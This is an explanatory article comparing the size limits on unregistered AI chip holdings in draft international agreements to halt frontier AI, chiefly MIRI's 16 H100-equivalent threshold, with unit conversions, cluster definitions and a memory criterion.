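# Proposed size limits on unmonitored AI chip holdings in draft international agreements

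## Why draft agreements limit unmonitored chips

Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements to halt or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. None is in force. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found that they largely rely on controlling the hardware needed to build these systems. Some drafts set a size limit on the AI computing hardware that a person, firm or university may keep without registering it or admitting inspectors. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. It sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips, which together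 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They hold that nobody yet knows how to build it safely and that building it could cause human extinction. They also cite war, misuse and extreme concentration of power as reasons for a halt. Whether a limit on unmonitored chips would work is a separate question from whether they are right about these risks. It also matters to governments that want only to slow or steer AI development, because, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, that takes largely the same infrastructure as stopping it.

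### Chips, training and operations

An AI chip is a processor built for, or well suited to, training and running AI models. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Its advantage over an ordinary processor is that it can do many calculations at the same time, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is more specialized and is made mainly for operations on large matrices. There is no sharp line between AI chips and other chips. Scher and colleagues include hardware designed for other purposes that could be effectively repurposed for AI, and they consider the combined speed of a set of chips rather than whether each one counts as an AI chip.

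During training, software feeds a model enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training, which uses the most computing, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. Running a finished model, or inference, means giving it an input and computing the output. A single copy needs little hardware. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Serving millions of users takes much more, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimated that running models already took up most of the world's AI computing.

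FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total arithmetic in a computing job, and FLOP/s measures how fast a machine does it. The two are related like distance and speed, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes them as a stock and a flow. A machine that does one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) every second completes 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. An H100 is rated at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about one petaFLOP per second. Limits on training are set in total FLOP, while limits on chips are set in FLOP/s because owning a chip means having a certain computing speed.

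### Why limits on training become limits on hardware

The drafters are worried about what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to set limits by capability, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. They therefore limit the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) also chose this measure because it is objective, though they grant that computation is only an indirect proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act already uses a FLOP threshold, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

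Rival states would struggle to verify a limit on the total computation used in a training run, because outsiders cannot see that total from outside the building where the run takes place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of one another's computing. Domestic rules have not solved the problem either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU's law, a US executive order since revoked and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found that all three depend on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

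A dangerous model is hard to control once it has been trained. A trained model is a set of files, which take up about one terabyte for the leading openly released models. Barnett argues that a state could probably never prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If the model were dangerous, the authorities would then have to watch every machine able to run it. This is the main reason drafters try to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

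Chips are easier to control than software. MIRI argues in its *Summary* of the draft that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so control should fall mainly on hardware. Sastry and colleagues gave the standard version of this argument in 2024. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a government or seller can withhold them far more easily than an algorithm or a trained model. Computing power is also simple to measure, and few firms make the chips.

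Much of the argument depends on the AI chip supply chain being narrow. Scher and colleagues report that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all of their main processors. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. A narrow supply chain also helps mostly with tracking unsold chips. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new chips than to find those already sold and scattered.

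Controlling AI through hardware is open to two real objections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many projects now depend less on large central facilities because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and training spread over several sites. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models may have dangerous abilities while needing little computation, and a limit on chips would not restrict those models. These objections weaken the case for counting chips but do not defeat it, because the drafts target large general-purpose models, for which scale still matters a lot.

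### From total operations to a number of chips

The link between a limit on training and a limit on hardware is one multiplication:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds = total operations

Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft does. Ten chips together do 10^16 operations per second, so they would take 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach the limit. One hundred chips would take about four months, and ten thousand would take a little over a day. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's rated speed, and at half speed these times double.

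The ban sets how much computation makes a run illegal, and the manufacturer sets each chip's speed, so the length of a secret run depends on the number of chips. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would mean little if anyone could keep 10,000 chips in an unregistered warehouse, because the run would be over before inspectors had any reason to visit. An owner with ten chips would have to run them for years, which gives informants and intelligence services time to notice. Scher and colleagues likewise write that limiting unmonitored operations per second would make an illegally large run "infeasibly slow".

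Inspectors enforce the training limit at monitored sites. Elsewhere, the limit depends on each owner having few chips. That works only while holdings stay separate. If ten owners with ten chips each could link them efficiently, the time needed would fall back to four months.

### Banning runs, registering chips and banning chips

The same documents limit both operations and chips, so readers can easily mistake a size limit for a harsher restriction.

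MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires prior approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban covers an activity, so it applies whether someone owns two chips or 200,000, although someone with two chips has no practical way to break it.

Most size limits trigger a duty to register chip holdings. Of the four drafts for which Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds, three impose licensing or monitoring on hardware above a given speed. Scher and colleagues would require every set of chips above their size limit to be kept in a facility declared to the agreement's technical body. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these holdings, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers where available, and would have to update it at least every 90 days.

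Owners would keep ownership of their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, if it accepted monitoring. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud-computing customers already do. Registration has precedents in arms control, such as the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared data on the locations of their declared strategic arms. It also has a precedent in AI policy. A US executive order issued in October 2023, and since revoked, required reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, if their networking was also fast enough. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer a reporting rule, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had reason to cheat.

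Two of the drafts in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison ban ownership of the hardware itself at the top end, prohibiting computing speeds far above the level at which licensing begins. Scher and colleagues considered a more thorough ban, in which states would destroy existing AI chips and stop making new ones. This would lengthen breakout time, the interval between a group's decision to build the forbidden system and its success. A country with working data centres could start at once, but if the chips and their supply chain were gone, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided that this benefit was not clearly worth losing everything useful that the chips do, because they thought inspectors could track chips and verify their use. The argument for a ban would be much stronger if inspectors could not do so.

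*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a related but milder measure, a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which would leave existing chips with their owners. Rival states could easily check compliance because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests grading the possible rules from no monitoring, through monitoring without restrictions and monitoring with some restrictions, to prohibition. MIRI's draft requires no monitoring of holdings below its size limit and applies monitoring with restrictions above it. Owners of holdings below the limit still may not pool or network their chips past it, rotate them among sites to evade monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

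### What monitoring involves

Monitoring in MIRI's draft is meant to distinguish permitted work, such as running an existing chatbot, from forbidden training. Inspectors could visit declared sites and would have continuing access to the chips, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could rerun a declared job to check the declaration. One crude method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a model does. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

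Some of this monitoring is routine in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The automated methods are much less ready. Barnett and colleagues rate the technological readiness of data-centre inspections as high and that of monitoring through special chip features as low, their grade for methods with no working prototype. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

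Monitoring on this scale is plausible for data centres but hard to imagine for every office or bedroom with a capable chip. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing from governance to guard against harms that include threats to personal privacy. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and consider it morally undesirable. A draft agreement that depends on inspection therefore has to exempt some hardware, but little enough that a prohibited training run on it would take impractically long.

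The exemption also depends on a judgement about how risky it is to run existing models. A few chips can run a frontier model, so an unmonitored owner can use any model whose files are in circulation. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed the creation of superintelligence by much. Barnett, writing in August 2026, would still let people run existing models freely, but warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by being run. Once such a model existed, monitoring would have to cover even small clusters that could run it.

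## The proposals and their numbers

Most proposals set no numerical limit on unmonitored AI hardware, and the limits in the rest range from eight chips to about a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals. Only three limit computing speed, and a fourth limits only the total computation in a training run. The other four deal with verification methods and do not specify numbers.

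The drafters use different units, so comparing their limits takes a small calculation. At the H100's rated speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, a limit of 10^17 converts like this:

10^17 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101 H100-equivalents

### Eight chips in the 2025 book

The lowest limit comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They propose gathering all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor it. In a passage quoted in fil-ter's review of the same title, they write that "the safest bet would be to set the threshold low" and suggest "the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024". The law would then forbid keeping "nine GPUs that powerful in your garage, unmonitored by the international authority".

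This wording limits only unmonitored chips, so an owner could have more than eight by accepting monitoring. It is less exact about which chip it means. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's companion website, gives the limit as eight H100s, but the H100 went on sale in 2022 and NVIDIA announced a faster generation in 2024.

The website also explains that the number is low because setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000 in 2025, so a limit that is too low would hamper only a few people with interesting projects. If the limit is too high, the authors believe, everyone dies. They conclude that it is not worth trying to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky. Asterisk magazine's review, *More Was Possible*, contrasted eight chips with the tens of thousands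 then used in frontier training. The limit was evidently meant to leave a wide margin, not to estimate where danger begins.

For anyone who shares their view of the risk, this is a good argument for a low limit. It does not explain why the limit should be eight chips, since the same reasoning would favour four over eight, and one over four. The only reason not to set the limit even lower is the burden it would place on owners and on the inspectors who must enforce it.

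### MIRI's 16 chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a full treaty text published on the book's companion website in the same month, allows 16 H100-equivalents. In a footnote, the drafters acknowledge that this is twice the book's figure and describe it as "likely still safe for some time yet". They write that they are not policymakers, know little about international law, and regard their numbers as best guesses. They expect that a real treaty might leave such details to separate documents. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, each country agrees the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

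Scher and colleagues kept the limit at 16 H100s in the report that MIRI released in November 2025. A 2026 revision also counts the chips' memory, so a set of chips can now exceed the limit on memory alone. In May 2026 MIRI repeated the figure in its summary and compared 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues formally published the report in July 2026. The limit has stayed at 16 through every version of the draft, although they have said from the start that it might need to change.

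The hardware limit is one part of a 15-article agreement. Article IV restricts training, and Article V deals with existing chips. Articles VI and VII cover the monitoring of chip factories and of how chips in declared facilities are used. Article VIII restricts research that would make powerful AI cheaper to build or the agreement harder to verify. Article XII allows sanctions against anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on their facilities. A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice.

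### Who would control the limit

The governing council changed much more between drafts than the limit on unmonitored chips did. The September 2025 draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would each have a seat, and ten other countries would be elected to two-year terms. Most decisions would need a simple majority.

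In the report by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, which could later admit others. The council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly.

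Under the September draft, a majority of the 15 could lower the size limit from 16 to eight even if Washington or Beijing objected. Under the later text, either government could block a lasting change. Because the council has to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, either government could apparently block those too. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather intelligence on each other independently.

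The smaller council is more realistic, since neither superpower is likely to let a majority of other states decide what its companies may own. But it is less fair to other countries, such as Brazil and India, which would have to enforce the limit on their own citizens without a vote on what it should be. The two council members could invite selected countries to join their discussions, but not to vote.

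The rules for medium-sized training runs also became stricter. In the September draft, a developer could go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed more time. The report requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

### What Article V asks of owners

Article V formally binds states, which would impose its duties on chip owners through their own laws. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this agreement would bring chips together in monitored facilities.

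Owners above the limit would have to do more than register their chips:

- They would have to keep the chips somewhere inspectors can reach. The draft's example is a site within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could tell it to merge some of them.
- They would need permission to move chips or sell them. The government would give at least 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch the transfer. The September draft gave inspectors only the chance to watch.
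- They could not simply throw chips away. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, and nobody could resell its parts without permission.
- They could not escape by dividing up what they have. Someone with 40 chips when the agreement took effect could not split them into three lots of fewer than 16.

The text is unclear about whether an owner of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two standard eight-chip servers, is exempt. It defines a covered chip cluster as one with a capacity "greater than" 16, but it describes exempt holdings as those with "less than" 16. It gives three of these servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, which suggests that two would be allowed.

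Other provisions could undo much of the exemption. The paragraphs on transfers and destruction refer to AI chips in general, so read literally they would require someone selling a single H100 to get international approval. Scher and colleagues do not seem to intend this. In their commentary, they ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and they write that they decided against registering every chip.

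Article VI causes a bigger problem because it would have inspectors track all newly made AI chips until they are installed in a declared cluster. On a strict reading, no new chip could go to a small owner, and the exemption would cover only chips already in circulation. It would then shrink as those chips wore out. To make the exemption for small users last, negotiators would have to write it into the rules on new chips as well.

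### Higher limits in other drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes two other proposals that limit hardware, both at much higher levels. *A Narrow Path* (April 2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for computing speeds above 10^17 operations per second (about 101 H100-equivalents) and ban speeds above 10^19 (about 10,100 H100-equivalents). *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets both thresholds ten times higher, at about 1,010 and 101,000 H100-equivalents.

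The conversions assume that the drafters meant 16-bit operations. An H100 does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so if they meant 8-bit operations, the same limits would allow only about half as many chips. MIRI avoids this ambiguity by naming a reference chip and stating its speed at a given precision.

Aguirre's lower line, about 1,000 H100s, is also not a true exemption. A cluster with fast internal connections that can do 10^18 operations per second would be subject to "a higher level of verification". Its chips would send data to a remote system that Aguirre calls a governor, and the owner would regularly need the governor's permission to go on computing. The phrase "higher level" implies that smaller clusters would still face some verification.

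Aguirre's approach also depends more on technology. Koopmanschap and Barten list on-site inspectors as part of MIRI's draft and *A Narrow Path*, but not of Aguirre's proposal. Aguirre thinks that software updates could add many of the controls he wants to existing chips, but that robust controls would need new generations of hardware. Such controls could cover small clusters without on-site inspections, but only if they resisted tampering by the owner.

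### Drafts without a number

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) proposes hardware controls that would let governments stop training runs above an agreed size. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as banning training above 10^25 FLOP, with no limit on computing speed. The controls include export restrictions, caps on chip production and licences built into the chips' own software. An authority could use them to restrict chips wherever they were, but the proposal sets no limit on how many chips a university or any other holder may have.

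In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed preparing the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. The controls would apply to "industrial-scale" hardware but not consumer hardware, though he did not say how many chips would count as industrial scale.

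An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would require states to ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. States would also report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware". The draft does not define a large concentration, so one government could declare every site with at least 100 chips, another only those with at least 50,000, and both could claim to comply.

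The draft defines advanced hardware as powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above the lower of the two training limits. A single H100 running at full 16-bit speed reaches that limit, 10^21 operations, in under 12 days. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, which the chip performs more slowly, but it would still reach the limit eventually. Almost any data-centre GPU therefore qualifies, so the limit on holdings depends on the word "large", which the draft does not define. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti later wrote with others, sets explicit hardware limits. It also raises the level at which training is banned to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in the 2023 treaty.

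### Two lapsed American rules

The United States has used numerical performance thresholds in its export controls on AI chips since October 2022. Two later rules set numbers for cluster size and order size, and the government has dropped both.

President Biden signed the first of them, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order's reporting threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100-equivalents, or some 6,300 times MIRI's limit.

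The gap is so large because the order had a different purpose, which was to inform the government about the biggest clusters. A company could have built a cluster of 90,000 H100s without reporting it, though sites of that size are hard to hide anyway. The order is therefore not a precedent for a limit anywhere near 16 chips.

Scher and colleagues describe a staged alternative to registering everything at once. Governments could start with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, cover those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and continue downwards. The first threshold would be almost exactly the same as the old American one. They acknowledge that a staged start would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

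The second rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It extended licensing of AI chip exports to most of the world but made an exception for small orders. A foreign buyer could receive chips with a combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 26.9 million each year without the seller needing a licence. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, so the conversion is:

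26,900,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 1,700 H100-equivalents a year

The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The framework's small-order exception allowed annual purchases of more than 100 times MIRI's limit. It didn't cap the total a buyer owned, so a buyer who used the full allowance for three years would have had about 5,100 H100-equivalents.

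### The limits side by side

The table runs from the lowest limit to the highest, followed by the two drafts that have no hardware number.

| Proposal or rule | Limit as written | H100-equivalents | What it measures | What happens above it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, book, September 2025 | Eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 | 8 | Number of chips | Illegal unless monitored | Too low costs little, too high could be fatal |
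| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, online draft, September 2025 | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Combined speed | Declared site with monitoring | Likely still safe for some time |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025, revised 2026 | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Combined speed, and memory since 2026 | Declared site with monitoring | Makes illegal training too slow |
| *A Narrow Path*, April 2025 | 10^17 FLOP/s; 10^19 FLOP/s | 101; 10,100 | Speed | Licence; ban | Supports limits on training |
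| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | 10^18 FLOP/s; 10^20 FLOP/s | 1,010; 101,000 | Speed of a fast-connected cluster | Remote permission; ban | Closer control of larger clusters |
| US export framework, January 2025, since dropped | TPP of 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year | Chips shipped to one buyer | Export licence | Spares small orders |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023, revoked | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | Speed of a connected cluster in one data centre | Report to government | Shows government the largest clusters |
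| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, June 2025 | None | None | Training runs only | Ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP | Makes a pause enforceable |
| Miotti, 2023 | "Large concentrations" | Undefined | Undefined | States report the hardware | Helps verify the cap on training |

The entries of eight and 16 chips all come from MIRI or its leaders, so they are not independent support for a very low limit. Nobody else in the table proposes a limit below about 100 chips. Asterisk's reviewer describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within AI safety, though that does not make its numbers wrong.

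The hardware limits also mean little without the training bans that go with them. MIRI would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would allow a thousand times as much, up to 10^27. Dividing each ban by the same draft's lower hardware limit gives the time an owner at that limit would need to reach the ban, with the chips running at full rated speed:

- MIRI: 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years
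- Aguirre: 10^27 ÷ 10^18 = 10^9 seconds, or 32 years
- *A Narrow Path*: 10^27 ÷ 10^17 = 10^10 seconds, or 317 years

By this measure MIRI's limit, the lowest of the three, leaves the smallest margin. But if MIRI is right that training becomes too risky at 10^24 FLOP, its limit leaves the largest. An owner at the lower limit in *A Narrow Path* would pass that point in less than four months, and one at Aguirre's in 12 days. Much of the disagreement over how many chips people may keep therefore comes from disagreement over how much training is dangerous. Someone who accepts a ban at 10^27 FLOP has little reason to insist on a limit of 16 chips, but leaving 1,000 chips unmonitored would be unsafe if the ban needs to be at 10^24.

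### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a limit on unmonitored chip holdings. The thresholds governments have adopted for AI models, such as the EU's, apply to the computation used in training and do not restrict how many chips anyone may own.

The drafters differ on how close an agreement is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described the architecture for a global pause in 2025 as "within reach", meaning that the technical and legal tools largely exist. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI does not expect states to adopt its draft in one step. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and that each start tracking AI hardware at home. They would then share information about their most important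 systems and hardware before negotiating limits they could verify. A 16-chip limit would come near the end of this process. The United States has moved away from the first stage, since the order that Trump revoked was a modest form of domestic tracking.

Earlier international statements on AI safety did not limit hardware. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China and more than 20 other countries agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI but set no limits on training or chips. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, which left each company to choose its own thresholds.

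## What counts as one holding

A limit of 16 chips needs a standard unit, because AI chips differ greatly in speed. It also needs a rule for which chips to count together, because the internet links almost every computer to every other. MIRI's draft covers both in the most detail.

### The unit

Scher and colleagues convert all hardware into H100-equivalents because one new chip can perform as many operations per second as several old ones. In their current text, one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or a TPP of 15,824. The September 2025 draft from If Anyone Builds It rounded these figures to 990 and 15,840. The reference chip is the SXM version of the H100, which goes into multi-chip servers. NVIDIA also sells the H100 as a slower expansion card, which counts as about three-quarters of an H100-equivalent.

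TPP comes from US export controls. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, points out that some people count this as one operation and others as two, so the same chip can be listed at two different speeds. The 2 in the formula counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Scher and colleagues also specify "non-sparse" speeds. Chipmakers often advertise a figure twice as high, which a chip reaches only if half the numbers are zeros that it can skip.

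NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,125 trillion multiply-accumulates. The conversion is:

2 × 1,125 × 16 = 36,000

36,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 2.28 H100-equivalents

The B200 does about 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and 2 × 2,250 × 8 is also 36,000. Most AI chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* similarly measures chips in bit-operations per second.

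For some chips, TPP depends on the bit length used to calculate it. Google lists the same speed for its TPU v4 in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, 275 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 2,200 at 8 bits and 4,400 at 16 bits. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra is especially fast in 4-bit arithmetic, where its TPP is about 60,000, compared with 40,000 in 16-bit. US export rules require exporters to report the highest value. Scher and colleagues do not specify which value to use, but adopting the US rule would easily fix this.

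Others define "H100-equivalent" differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's 8-bit speed by that of an H100. This usually gives the same result as TPP, but it rates a TPU v4 at 0.14 H100-equivalents instead of 0.28. In the notes to its supercomputer data, Epoch AI warns that the term "isn't a well defined measurement" and offers its figures as a rough sense of scale. That is good enough for industry statistics, but an owner who could lose property for exceeding the limit by one chip needs an exact rating.

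In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security already requires an independent laboratory to confirm the TPP and memory of chips before exporters can send them to China under a more lenient licensing policy. An international body could use similar tests to publish a rating for each model of chip. Owners would then only need to look up the ratings for their chips and add them together. Applicants for US export licences already add up TPP chip by chip, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations.

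### What a speed rating leaves out

Scher and colleagues refer to a cluster's "effective" capacity, but they calculate it by adding the rated speeds of its chips. This method overstates what loosely connected hardware can do. Forty-eight fast gaming PCs count for as much as 16 H100s, although slow connections make them far worse for training a large model. Adding rated speeds is probably still the right choice, because inspectors can check a chip's rating but would have to run experiments to find out how well a particular set of chips works together.

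Measuring chips by TPP can also understate their usefulness, which is a more serious error. NVIDIA designed its H20 for the Chinese market and cut its speed to meet US export limits, so by TPP it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Yet *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at running models, a task that depends heavily on a chip's memory. The gap between rated speed and usefulness is also growing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6 times.

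Scher and colleagues accept this weakness because their limit targets training, where they consider speed more important than memory or other features. If an agreement ever had to restrict running models too, H100-equivalents would be a poor unit. The United States has already had to abandon one outdated computer rating, composite theoretical performance, which it used in its export controls. According to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006), that formula failed to distinguish cheap machines built from ordinary processors from specialised supercomputers of much greater military importance.

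### Which chips to add together

In MIRI's draft, a covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in total.
- Their owner has networked them to do work together, whatever the speed of the links.

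The condition on location applies even to chips that are not plugged in, so a dealer with 20 unsold H100s in a stockroom has a covered cluster. One reason to count unconnected chips is that an owner can connect chips in one room within days and disconnect them just as quickly before an inspection. An inspector can also count chips more reliably than she can establish how they were wired last month.

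Under the condition on links, one holding can span more than one building. Fast connections are essential for training frontier models with current methods, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. They wanted to ensure that ordinary people never crossed the threshold by accident. A good home connection carries about 1 Gbit/s, while a standard eight-H100 server has eight network ports of 400 Gbit/s each.

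The drafters made this test harder to apply by defining the bandwidth as a sum, which could mean the total across a whole set of machines or the total between any two of them. Under the first meaning, 26 homes with 1 Gbit/s connections would exceed 25 Gbit/s, which defeats the purpose of choosing a figure above home internet speeds. Under the second, those homes stay well below the threshold. The second meaning fits the drafters' explanation much better, and the text should state it.

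The condition on joint work covers chips connected by slower links. Unlike location and link speed, it depends on how the owner uses the hardware. Two offices with nine H100s each would have one covered cluster while they trained a model together, but two exempt holdings if they stopped. An inspector could not tell which was the case by looking at the machines in one office.

The revoked US executive order used a narrower definition, covering a cluster only if its machines were in one data centre and had links faster than 100 Gbit/s. MIRI's definition requires only one of its conditions to be met, so it also covers unconnected chips in one room and connected chips in different cities. The wider definition suits a limit meant to prevent secret training.

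The bans on splitting up large holdings and on rotating chips among sites protect this boundary. Without them, owners could split large holdings into exempt ones during the 120 days before the first register is due, or move chips ahead of inspectors, whose count covers only one place on one day. Both bans depend on motive. A university may move a server because a laboratory has closed, but not to escape registration.

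### The memory limit

MIRI announced in April 2026 that a set of chips is also a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which AI chips use for the model and data they are working on. Sixteen H100s with 80 GB each have this much memory. MIRI added this criterion to the definition because owners could meet a limit based only on speed by dividing up their hardware.

The change greatly affects what owners of newer chips may keep, because chipmakers have added memory faster than the old limit allowed for. IFP describes NVIDIA's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 at 141 GB, with practically the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X at 256 GB. The table applies both limits to these and other chips, using the highest TPP that the makers' specifications support.

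| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Memory each | Most chips within the speed limit | Most chips within the memory limit | Largest exempt set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | 1.00 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.31 | 256 GB | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2.28 | 192 GB | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 3.79 | 288 GB | 4 | 4 | 4 |
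| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 32 GB | 17 | 40 | 17 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming) | 0.42 | 32 GB | 37 | 40 | 37 |
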